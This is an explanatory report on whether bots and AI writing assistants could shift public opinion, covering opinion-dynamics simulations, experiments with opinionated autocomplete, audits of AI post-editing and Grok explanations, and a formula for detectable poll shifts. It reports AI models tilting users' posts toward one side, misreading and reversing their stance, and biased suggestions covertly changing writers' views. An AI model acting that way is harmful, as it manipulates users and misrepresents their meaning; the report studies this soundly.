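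In a fully mixed population split 30 to 70, even the smaller camp could therefore end up as the only one heard, depending on who happens to be speaking early on. Bots could influence this outcome because they can keep posting however much opposition they meet.

### How a few bots can decide an argument

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated that situation. Their network had 1,000 users, half on each side, according to The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019), so 2 to 4% means roughly 20 to 40 bots. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, reused the model's rules for human users and set them out in full:

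1. Each user has an opinion, for or against, that never changes.
2. Each user also has a fixed willingness to self-censor, a random number between 0 and 1.
3. At every step, the user looks at the neighbours who are speaking and calculates the opinion climate, (supporters − opponents) ÷ (supporters + opponents). Silent neighbours don't count.
4. The user adds the result to a running score, which cannot fall below zero, and converts the score into a confidence level of 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)) − 1.
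5. The user speaks if this confidence is higher than their willingness to self-censor.

(Cabrera and colleagues print the formula without the final −1, but confidence could then never fall below 1 and nobody would go silent.)

A user with a score of 0.5 has a confidence of 0.24, so with a willingness to self-censor of 0.4, the user stays silent. If three speaking neighbours agree with the user and one disagrees, the climate is +0.5, the score rises to 1, confidence rises to 0.46 and the user starts to speak. If three disagree and one agrees, the score and confidence both fall to zero. When a user starts or stops speaking, the climate changes for that user's neighbours, so one user falling silent can set off a cascade.

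Without bots, each side won about half of the time. In a highly polarised setting, the side with bots won about 66% of the time, depending on the bots' position in the network and how densely it was connected. Ross and colleagues also report that the most central user's opinion became the final consensus 60 to 70% of the time, so having bots helped a side about as much as having that user. An evenly split network in which everybody watches everybody else is easy to tip, even without bots.

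The 66% is also a probability, and the bots' side lost a third of the time. Of the 66 arguments it would win out of 100, it would have won about 50 without the bots. Someone who observed a single network could not tell whether the bots had changed the outcome.

### Why polls might miss the change

About 500 people privately held each view throughout every run of this simulation. A count of public posts might show near-unanimity while an anonymous poll showed an even split. The 2 to 4% is therefore a threshold for what people say in public and cannot be read as the share of AI-generated text that would move collective opinion.

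The two could still be linked in real life. People might adopt a view because it seems popular, as the experiments with comments suggest, or give an interviewer the answer that feels safe. The simulation's rules don't include either possibility.

The threshold also depends on the assumption that opinion is evenly split. Cabrera and colleagues found that their version of the model was most sensitive to this assumption. Once a view's share fell below about 30%, almost none of its holders kept speaking. If opinion were divided 75 to 25, it would be much harder for a few bots to help the smaller side prevail.

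Real networks also contain communities, which the original simulation left out. When Cabrera and colleagues added them, one side was less likely to fall completely silent in networks with more, smaller communities, because a minority could survive in some of them. They assigned opinions at random within each community. People in real communities tend to be like-minded, which should protect minorities further, so 2 to 4% is probably too low for a real platform.

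Gallwitz and Kreil, in *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, dismissed the simulation as "methodologically bizarre". They objected that its creators could not name one account they considered a social bot, and that no program could then pass for a human in a political discussion. Language models have since made the second objection obsolete, but the first still applies, because a simulation can show what bots would do under its rules without showing that anyone has deployed such bots in those numbers.

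### Copying and stubbornness

In the voter model, a randomly chosen person copies the opinion of a random contact, and the process repeats. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) adds zealots, who never change their opinions but whom others can copy. A bot with a fixed message fits that description well.

In a fully mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone, long-run average support for a side is A/(A + B). A is the number of stubborn members on that side, and B is the number on the other. People who copy at random reproduce the mix of opinions around them, so only the stubborn members pull support consistently in one direction.

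With 10 stubborn members on each side, average support for each side is 50%. Adding two bots to one side raises its support to 12/22, or 54.5%. If no human is stubborn, B is zero and the formula gives 100%, so even one bot eventually wins everyone over. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) gives the same result for any finite population.

The formula does not include population size, so two bots would have the same long-run effect on a million people as on a thousand. But that effect would take much longer in the larger population. Under Mobilia and colleagues' equations, if people copy someone once a week on average, 22 stubborn members would take about seven months to move a population of 1,000 halfway to its long-run average, and about 600 years to do the same with a population of a million.

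Support also drifts by chance. With 10 stubborn members on each side, its standard deviation is about 11 percentage points, so even a poll of the whole population could not reliably reveal a shift of 4.5 points.

The assumption about stubborn people affects the results most. The table applies the formula to 1,000 people and 20 bots that all support the same side. The last column leaves out the bots, since a poll should include only people.

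| Stubborn people on each side | Average support among people who can change | Average support among all 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| 100 | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| 333 | 51.5% | 50.5% |

The same 20 bots can convert everybody or move the average by half a point. Two polls of 1,000 people can detect a shift of about 6.3 percentage points on a yes/no question, so they would reliably detect only the changes in the first two rows. In the last row, two thirds of people hold fixed views, as in the made-up example by Gelman and colleagues. Judging by the field experiments on campaigns, that row is probably closer to the truth for a presidential election than the first two, while an unfamiliar ballot measure might fit a higher row better.

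The response can also change at a threshold. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a variant in which the chance of copying a view is not simply proportional to the number of contacts who hold it. With few stubborn members, the population tends to be on one side or the other. Above a critical number of stubborn members, opinion stays around a single intermediate level.

### Indirect influence

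Bots in real networks often have few human followers. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) argue that this could make them more effective. They adapted a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in which people are more willing to learn from those who resemble them.

The simulation had 144 people, each with three beliefs and links to 12 others, and one bot whose beliefs never changed. One of the bot's beliefs was new to everyone else. When one person messaged another about a belief they disagreed on, the recipient adopted the sender's belief with a probability equal to the share of beliefs they had in common. For example, if they agreed on two of the three beliefs, the recipient adopted the sender's third belief two thirds of the time. People who agreed on nothing could not influence each other.

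Keijzer and Mäs varied the bot's activity and the share of people connected to it, and ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times. On average, the new belief spread less widely when the bot was more active or better connected. A strong bot quickly made its contacts so much like itself that their other friends stopped listening to them. A weak bot changed its contacts slowly, so they kept enough in common with their friends to pass the belief on.

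At one low level of activity, with the least connected bot, 5% of the population adopted the belief as direct contacts of the bot and 79% adopted it through indirect links. With the best connected bot, those shares were 73% and 4%. These figures imply that total adoption fell from about 84% to 77%, which was still most of the population.

The model contained no stubborn people, so a single bot could convince most of the population, and the absolute numbers mean little. The mechanism is more interesting because, if it operates in real networks, comparing people who saw many Russian posts with people who saw few would miss any effect that spread through friends. Keijzer and Mäs call the mechanism a largely untested hypothesis. They found the same pattern in several kinds of simulated network but did not test it on people.

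### A threshold of 1%

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) reports an even lower threshold than Ross and colleagues, but for a different outcome. In the simulation, users have short news feeds and either post something new or reshare an item from their feed, choosing more appealing items more often. The appeal of a human post matches its quality, while bot posts have no quality but can still be appealing.

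The average quality of posts in circulation fell abruptly once people followed about 1% of the bots. Beyond that point, making the bots' posts more attractive had little effect because feeds were already full of them.

The 1% refers to links between people and bots, not to a share of accounts or text. In a network with 1,000 bots, it would mean the average person followed ten of them. For someone who follows 100 accounts, that would be one in ten. By contrast, few people in the Twitter survey followed even one Russian account in 2016.

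Lou and colleagues compared their simulation with data from Twitter and Facebook. With suitable settings, it reproduced the finding that low-quality articles can spread as widely as good ones, and the tendency of human shares to grow faster than bot shares. But other settings produced different patterns, so the match does not establish that the real threshold is 1%. The simulation also does not include opinions, so it cannot show whether a feed full of worthless posts would change anyone's views.

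### Simulated users that run on language models

Newer simulations replace the equations with language models. Each simulated user has a written description of a personality and an opinion, reads other users' posts and writes replies. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) argues that equations cannot capture tone, emotion or the wording of an argument. In its simulation, a limited number of manipulators considerably increased polarisation, and countermeasures generally failed to return it to its original level.

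Some of this increase follows from the set-up. The researchers turned existing users into manipulators by giving them extreme opinions, then measured polarisation across everyone in the network, including the manipulators. If opinions on a scale from −1 to 1 have a variance of 0.25 around zero, moving five users in 100 to the two extremes raises the variance by about 15% before anyone has read a post. The manipulators also pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, which might barely change the average that polls usually report.

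A more basic problem is that the result may depend on which language model plays the users. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) tested six models on the same task. Ten agents with different initial views discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds and answered a questionnaire after each round. The standard deviation of their opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.47 to 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is close to consensus, but only to 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5.

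Some agents' opinions changed even without discussion. When the researchers only repeated the questionnaire, the spread rose to 0.60 with GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 with Claude Opus 5. A researcher who used only Opus 5 and didn't run this comparison might have concluded that discussion makes people's opinions converge.

The models also differed in stubbornness, the property that matters most in the voter model. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues told some agents to be committed to one side. Those running on GPT-4.1 held their positions, but only 60% of those running on Opus 5 finished on the side they started on. The choice of model could therefore make the same simulated bots look powerful or weak. The models ranked much the same on a second issue, the four-day week, so these seem to be stable traits.

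The study included no people, so it cannot show which model behaves most like them. A language model can write a convincing post by a wavering voter even if the opinions it expresses don't change at the rate real voters' opinions do.

### Tests against real opinions

Researchers calibrate a model by choosing its settings to match data, and validate it by checking its predictions against other data. Cabrera and colleagues instead validated their model by watching small simulations step by step, trying extreme cases, reproducing some of Ross and colleagues' results without bots, and varying the inputs. These checks show that the program follows its rules, but real people may behave differently.

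Later work does not provide much independent support either. *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026) uses the same comparison between confidence and self-censorship, and *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025) extends the game by Gaisbauer and colleagues to more realistic networks. Similar results from these models could reflect their shared assumptions.

The voter model has been compared with real data more extensively. Mobilia and colleagues showed that its random swings can resemble American presidential results from 1876 to 2004, though only qualitatively. *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (Vendeville, 2025) applied a version with stubborn members to Twitter users during the 2017 French presidential election. The model's predictions for individual users closely matched their actual political leanings.

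Such a close match could occur even if users never influenced each other, because left-wing users tend to follow other left-wing users, so their contacts' politics would predict their own anyway. To estimate the effect of bots, researchers need to know how people's opinions change when their contacts' opinions change.

*D-MODD* (2026) describes a model fitted to changes in users' opinions in a large online network, based on how likely a user was to move from one position to another. The opinions were inferred from online activity and may differ from what the same people would tell a pollster. Fitting a model to these changes also does not by itself show how much of the change a bot could cause.

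The most discouraging evidence comes from *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026), which tested several models on the European Social Survey, a repeated survey of people's views across Europe. The models did well on artificial data but failed to predict later years of the real survey. Calibration made most of them "freeze", meaning that their best prediction for the next year was a copy of the previous one.

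## AI that rewrites what ordinary users post

AI can tilt a public discussion even if nobody is trying to influence it. Many people ask a language model to polish a post before publishing it, and the polished version may favour one side slightly more than the draft did.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues measured this tilt in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* and simulated how it could spread through a social network. In the most extreme case, average opinion shifted by 8.9 times the tilt from a single round of editing. There is good evidence that language models tilt posts, but the amplification follows from assumptions about how readily people adopt their contacts' opinions, and nobody has yet observed it in a real population.

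### How nine models changed people's posts

Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine language models improve posts that people had written on Twitter and turn one-sentence arguments from websites into posts. They instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Eight were open models that anyone can download, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and Donald Trump.

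The researchers built five classifiers for each topic. Each one compared a text with typical human texts for and against, then scored it from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They used a weighted average of the five scores to measure the opinion the text expressed. This method put 87% of the human posts and 90% of the human arguments on the correct side. They calculated the bias of an edit by subtracting the original text's score from the new text's score.

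The main analysis excluded edits that reversed a post's stance, because few users would publish a post that contradicted their views. Even without those edits, Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts on all six Twitter topics by a statistically significant amount, against atheism and in favour of the other five. In one example, another model rewrote a wry remark about feminism to say the writer was "proud" to stand up for equality, which raised its score from 0.70 to 0.97.

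The direction of the tilt is clearest in the texts that switched sides when edited. The table gives the percentage of texts on each side that switched. The gun control and death penalty rows come from the task of turning arguments into posts.

| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
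| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Concern about climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 17% | 2% | 6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 12% | 0.7% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |

Some of these switches happened because the model misread the post. One post expressed mock alarm that ice was cracking in summer and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The model treated the alarm as sincere and changed the hashtag to one calling for climate action. A user would probably notice that, but might miss a smaller change in emphasis.

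Part of the tilt may come from a more positive tone rather than from politics. Gemma's edits made posts more favourable to both Clinton and Trump, which is hard to explain as a political preference, and AI-written web pages also tend to have a more positive tone than human ones. But tone cannot explain why edits turned so many arguments for the death penalty into arguments against it. Gemma's tilt in favour of abortion also weakened, and eventually reversed, when the researchers told it to support conservative views.

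A model's stated opinion doesn't reliably predict how it will edit posts. The correlation between the two was only 0.41 across models and topics. On atheism, the models tended to express a positive view when asked, but to make posts more negative when editing them.

### How a small tilt can grow

Tsirtsis and colleagues calculated how such edits could affect a whole network by adapting a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person in the Friedkin-Johnsen model has a fixed initial view and a current view that can change. In every round, the current view becomes a weighted average of the initial view and the views that the person's contacts appear to hold. The weight on the initial view is the person's stubbornness, λ. With λ = 0.3, the initial view counts for 30% and the contacts' apparent views for 70%. In the voter model, by contrast, people either copy a contact's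 view completely or never change.

The AI changes what the contacts appear to think. A person whose view is x publishes a post that expresses

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν.

Here ν is the AI's neutral point, the view it leaves unchanged, and 1 − m is how strongly it pulls other views towards that point. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, a view of 0.2 appears as 0.3, and a view of 0.9 appears as 0.86.

The one-off bias is the average change that the AI makes to people's initial views, before they have influenced each other:

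one-off bias = (1 − m)(ν − average initial view).

Suppose the average initial view is 0.45, slightly against. The one-off bias is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the posts people see average 0.50. After the first round, the average view is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.485. In the second round, people write from this higher average and the AI edits their posts again, so the posts average 0.528 and the average view rises to about 0.505. The AI has the same effect as an extra contact whom everyone shares and whose opinion is always ν.

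The process does not continue indefinitely, because everyone's initial view keeps pulling them back. The average settles at the value x that solves x = λa + (1 − λ)(mx + (1 − m)ν), where a is the average initial view. Rearranging gives

final shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

In the example, the amplification factor is 0.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.59, and the final shift is about 0.08. Average opinion moves from 0.45 to 0.53, crossing the midpoint. If people stopped using the AI, average opinion would drift back to 0.45, so the shift is reversible, unlike a cascade in Granovetter's model.

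This formula is exact only if everyone is equally stubborn, the AI edits every post in the same way, and each person exerts as much total influence as they receive, as happens when friends influence each other equally. The factor exceeds 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which is impossible when λ is 0.5 or more. The next table varies only the stubbornness in the example.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Final shift |
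|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.161 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.042 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.005 |

The same editing tool could thus move average opinion by 16% of the scale or by 0.5%. Researchers have tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model on real people, including members of book clubs and negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. People in such groups talk at length and may be much less stubborn than someone scrolling past a stranger's post about abortion.

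### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma's edits, and varied the share of users who had the AI edit their posts. In the main runs, 40% of users initially leaned in favour and average stubbornness was 0.3. Average opinion on abortion stayed negative when nobody used AI, and became more positive as more people used it. Opinion tended to shift more on topics where Gemma's edits were more biased. Simulations on networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

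The formula roughly shows why the share of AI users matters. If the AI edited a random 60% of posts in the worked example, its average pull would fall from 20% to 12%, and the final shift would fall from 0.08 to about 0.055.

The largest amplification, 8.9 times, came from simulations in which 60% of users relied on AI to edit their posts about abortion. The simulations varied stubbornness and the initial balance of opinion, and the shift was greatest when opinion was nearly balanced and the AI favoured the smaller side. Under the simple formula, a factor of 8.9 would require stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, meaning that people formed at least 90% of their view from what others seemed to think. Because the figure is a ratio, it can be large even when the shift in opinion is small. If an edit tilted posts by 0.002, amplifying that 8.9 times would move average opinion by less than 0.02.

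The shifts would probably have been smaller with a more recent model than Gemma. GPT-5.6 Luna switched far fewer posts to the other side on most topics, but the researchers did not report network simulations based on its edits.

### How one instruction changed Grok's explanations

AI can also change how people interpret posts that it has not edited. The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the chatbot Grok gives background information. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature with the instructions that X had published. They requested five explanations, each with three claims, for each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and had GPT-5.4 classify the 1,170 claims.

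Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones (95% interval, 9 to 38 points).

They then removed each of X's four content guidelines in turn. The one that encouraged "challenging mainstream narratives" where necessary accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. A platform can therefore, intentionally or not, change the direction of a very large number of explanations by editing one sentence.

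The audit covered one topic, used posts from about 2016, and did not test whether the explanations changed readers' minds. The biases might partly cancel out for someone who saw both Gemma's edits, which favoured the pro-choice side, and Grok's explanations, which favoured the pro-life side.

### How biased suggestions affect the writer

Experiments suggest that AI can directly affect the person who writes a post. The network model leaves out this effect and includes only the change in what the writer's contacts see. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two groups received suggestions from GPT-3 as they typed. The researchers had instructed the model to praise social media for one group and criticise it for the other.

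People who wrote with a biased assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had no assistant. The favourable assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, or roughly 6 points out of 100 if answers have a standard deviation of 30.

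Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help, and about a quarter of participants accepted none of its suggestions. But few noticed its bias. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

A follow-up study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a larger effect on more political subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point towards the AI's side on a scale from 1 to 5, which is nearly 12 points out of 100. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, gives more detail about the two experiments:

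- In the first, with 1,485 people, suggestions that appeared during writing had a stronger effect than a list of the same arguments shown beforehand. Even the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions changed their views.
- In the second, with 1,097 people, the researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier. Opinions moved towards the AI's side among people who received suggestions but not in the control group. Warning people about the bias did not reduce the effect.

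*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, offers one possible explanation. Writers began to evaluate and develop the ideas the assistant suggested instead of searching their memory for ideas, so a suggestion could influence them even if they rejected its wording.

These experiments tested strongly biased assistants, whose effects may be very different from those of ordinary ones. In the 2023 study, 86% of the assistant's suggested complete sentences argued for the intended side. An assistant with a slight, unintended bias would presumably change its users' views much less. The researchers in that study also chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. Both studies measured the effect soon after the writing task, so it is unclear how much would remain a month later.

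### The size of the tilt to human readers

The network model treats a classifier's score as an opinion, but a score of 0.97 means only that a text clearly resembles others on its side, not that its author supports the cause at 97 out of 100. Rewriting a joke as a slogan can raise the score sharply even if readers already understood the joke. A final shift of 0.08 in the model therefore does not necessarily correspond to an 8-point shift in a survey.

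Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote its own version from each writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating, and the writers could edit it. The writers changed only 23% of the AI versions, usually very slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

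About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI might have helped. They rated the writers' political opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when they read the AI-assisted versions. Across the 20 qualities rated on such a scale, the AI changed their impressions about half as much when it reworked a finished paragraph as when it wrote one from only a numerical rating.

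When AI makes people on both sides sound more extreme, the shifts partly cancel, so the apparent average moves less than if everyone were pushed towards one side. If 60% of users support a policy and 40% oppose it, and AI makes each of them appear 4.5 points more extreme, the apparent average moves by only 0.6 × 4.5 − 0.4 × 4.5 = 0.9 points, towards the majority. The straight-line formula does not account for this, because in it both sides move towards a single neutral point.

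By contrast, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. Whether AI makes writing more one-sided, more extreme or more neutral seems to depend on the task and on how people use the tool.

The exaggeration may be hard to remove. When Röttger and colleagues instructed the models to preserve the writer's position, it did not shrink significantly. They more than halved it with a system that generated several versions and chose the one closest to the writer's apparent position. But writers then preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%, so a company that removed the exaggeration might make its product less popular.

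### How often people use the AI's wording

In the main simulations, people who use AI have it edit everything they write in every round. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 680 Americans, suggests that real use is less consistent. Participants discussed pets, oats and universal basic income in groups of five, some with AI tools built into the platform. Of those who had a chat assistant, 94% used it at least once, but only 13 to 16% of their comments shared wording with its output. For a tool that suggested ways to start a comment, the figure was 16 to 19%.

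If the AI edited 15% of posts rather than all of them, the final shift in the worked example would fall from 0.08 to about 0.016. That estimate may be too low, because people can take an idea from a chatbot and put it in their own words. But readers may discount posts that sound automated. In Møller and colleagues' experiment, every AI tool increased the number of dislikes.

The shift in opinion could depend on who uses AI as well as how often they use it. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a version of their model in which people with stronger opinions were less likely to use AI. The average opinion moved even further in the AI's direction, so lower use does not always mean a smaller shift.

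### The effect on different kinds of groups

The network model also implies that the same AI will have a larger effect on groups whose average view is further from the AI's neutral point. With λ = 0.3, m = 0.8 and a neutral point of 0.5, a group that starts at 0.2 would move by about 0.095, while one that starts at 0.45 would move by about 0.016.

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, found a similar pattern by a different method. Language models played people with various backgrounds, who discussed 50 controversial statements over seven rounds. In some runs, the simulated people also consulted an AI assistant. The researchers compared average ratings on a five-point scale after the last round between runs with and without the assistant.

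An assistant instructed to be neutral changed the average rating by 0.069 points in mixed groups and 0.123 points in groups of similar people, or about 1.7 and 3.1 points out of 100. Similar people tended to reinforce each other's views, and the assistant pulled them back towards the middle. In mixed groups, other members already supplied opposing views. The effect was larger when the assistant disagreed with people and knew their background, at 0.211 points in mixed groups.

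These figures measure the average size of the changes, not a shift towards one side, because Grisold and Schneider ignored the direction of each change before averaging. A rise on one statement and an equal fall on another therefore count as two changes instead of cancelling out. Random variation between runs also increases the figures. The results from the three models that stood in for people often differed on which statements the assistant affected most, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.4.

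If the pattern holds among real people, a neutral AI could move left-wing and right-wing communities towards the middle without changing the national average. Polls that report only the average would not show this shift.

### The missing evidence from real platforms

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered its users an AI tool for improving posts. In July, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company was replacing it with a proofreader that keeps the user's voice. The change may not remove the tilt entirely, since Abdulhai and colleagues found that language models changed the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. People can also still paste drafts into any chatbot.

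No study has shown that LinkedIn's tool changed its users' opinions. The lack of such a finding is weak evidence that the tool had no effect, because heavy AI users on LinkedIn seldom post about politics and ordinary polls would not detect a shift of a point or two. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about networks come from a model and call for a large study on a real platform.

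To measure the editing tool's effect, the platform would have to give it to whole communities rather than scattered individuals, because people without the tool would still read posts edited with it. Removing the tool everywhere at once, as LinkedIn did, leaves no comparison group.

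## An estimate of the share that polls would detect

Under one plausible set of assumptions, AI-generated text arguing for one side would have to make up about 12% of what people read about an issue to move average opinion by 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. If opposing messages cancelled half of the effect, the share would have to be about 28%. Both figures come from a simple formula, and most of its inputs are educated guesses. Changing one input at a time gives answers from about 1% to 94%, and some combinations make a 1-point shift impossible at any share.

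### The formula and a worked example

The formula multiplies four quantities:

population shift = R × E(k) × P × (1 − C)

R is the fraction of people the text reaches, and k is the number of AI posts arguing for one side that each of them sees, counting articles and comments as posts. E(k) is the immediate effect of those posts, P is persistence and C is the offset. If a person sees n posts about an issue, and a share s of them are AI posts arguing for that side, then k = s × n.

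The example rests on five assumptions:

- The text reaches everyone (R = 1).
- Each person sees 50 posts about the issue between two polls (n = 50).
- At the second poll, 40% of the immediate effect remains (P = 0.4).
- Nobody argues back (C = 0).
- The immediate effect is E(k) = 10(1 − e^(−k/20)) scale points.

On this curve, the first post moves a reader by about 0.5 points and the twentieth by about 0.2. The total never exceeds 10 points, however many posts the reader sees. At a 12% share, each person sees 6 AI posts. Their combined immediate effect is 2.6 points, and 40% of that is just over 1 point.

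Detecting a 1-point shift reliably takes two polls of about 14,000 people each. Two polls of 1,000 each would show a significant difference only about 12% of the time. Even if AI wrote every post, the shift would be 3.7 points, slightly below the 3.8-point minimum that two polls of 1,000 can reliably detect.

The curve is a guess, but the available evidence doesn't contradict it. It gives the first post an effect of 0.5 points, about 8% of the effect that a 200-word AI message had in a survey. That is within the experts' range of 1% to 60% for real-life video advertising. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, people averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned UBI if the chatbot argued for it and 1.8 if it argued against it. For two mentions, the curve gives an immediate effect of about 1 point, or 0.4 points after fading. The experiment found an effect of roughly 1 point, and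 its 95% interval, 0 to about 2.4, includes both estimates.

The 12% figure includes AI text on only one side. If AI also wrote for the other side, its total share would have to be higher. Suppose that 70% of the AI text about a policy supports it and 30% opposes it, and that both sides' posts follow the same curve. AI would then have to write about 42% of what people read to move average opinion by 1 point. If the split were 55 to 45, the shift would never exceed 0.3 points. Small imbalances have little effect because the curve flattens, so the larger side's extra posts move opinion less than the smaller side's first ones.

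### Which inputs matter most

The table shows the share needed for a 1-point shift when one input changes and the others keep their values from the example.

| Input | Value in the example | Weaker assumption | Share needed | Stronger assumption | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (R) | 1 | 0.5 | 28% | – | – |
| Posts seen about the issue (n) | 50 | 12 | 48% | 500 | 1.2% |
| Persistence (P) | 0.4 | 0.14 | 50% | 0.6 | 7% |
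| Offset (C) | 0 | 0.5 | 28% | – | – |
| Immediate effect of the first post | 0.5 points | 0.06 points | 94% | 3.7 points | 1.3% |

The estimate depends most on the effect of a single post in everyday life. The values in the last row are 1% and 60% of the survey effect, the lowest and highest answers that Chen and colleagues got from their experts. The experts' median answer of 14% would give a share of about 6%. Nobody has measured this effect for text that people come across while scrolling.

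The number of posts a person reads about the issue matters nearly as much. A 1-point shift takes about six AI posts per person, which is about 1% of the total if the person reads 500 posts and half if they read 12. The figure of 12 comes from CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, an article from a health news service at the University of Minnesota. Facebook's roughly 233 million American users viewed links about COVID-19 vaccines 2.7 billion times in the first three months of 2021, or about 12 times each. Most issues get less attention than vaccines did then, but the count leaves out posts without links.

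The lower value for persistence comes from the study that compared AI with expert debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed its participants again in September 2026 and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But an ongoing campaign keeps adding posts whose effects have not yet faded. If the second poll took place just after people had read all the posts, P would be close to 1 and the share needed would be about 4%.

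Reach depends on the kind of text. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, and that about 42% of those users search for information with them. That is roughly a fifth of adults (R = 0.21). Even if all the posts these adults saw were AI text supporting one side, average opinion would move by less than 0.8 points.

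Reach, persistence and offset limit how far opinion can shift. A 1-point shift is possible only if R × P × (1 − C) is at least 0.11. The product is 0.4 in the example, but it would fall to 0.1 if the text reached half of the population and opposing messages cancelled half of its effect. No share would then be enough. Neither assumption is extreme, so a realistic campaign could easily fail to shift opinion by 1 point.

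The offset could also be negative, if people who change their minds go on to influence others. In the most extreme simulation in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, the network multiplied the AI's tilt by 8.9. If it multiplied persuasion by the same factor, a share of about 1% would be enough for polls to detect. That simulation assumed that people form their views mainly from what others seem to think, so 1% is better treated as a lower limit than as a forecast.

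### Other shapes for the response

The curve assumes that each additional post adds less than the one before. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, found this pattern for belief in trivia, such as how long giraffes are pregnant. They showed people statements up to 27 times and asked a week later how true each one seemed. Belief kept rising with repetition, but the second encounter added the most. The increase was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of encounters added about the same amount.

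Trivia is a favorable test of repetition, because people have no reason to resist trivial facts. Hassan and Barber also describe a study in which a newspaper article repeated a claim about small loans and poverty. Some readers saw the repetition as an attempt to persuade them and believed the claim less as a result.

The next table compares four shapes, with everything else as in the example. The first post has the same effect under the logarithmic curve as under the original curve. The straight line adds 0.5 points for every post, which matches the earlier assumption of 1 scale point for every 10 percentage points of exposure. The tipping point is at 25%, and the immediate effect is zero below it and 10 points above it.

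| People in each of two polls | Original curve | Logarithmic curve | Straight line | Tipping point at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Not reached | Not reached | 38% | 25% |
| 4,000 | 25% | Not reached | 19% | 25% |
| 14,000 | 12% | 68% | 10% | 25% |
| 39,000 | 7% | 15% | 6% | 25% |

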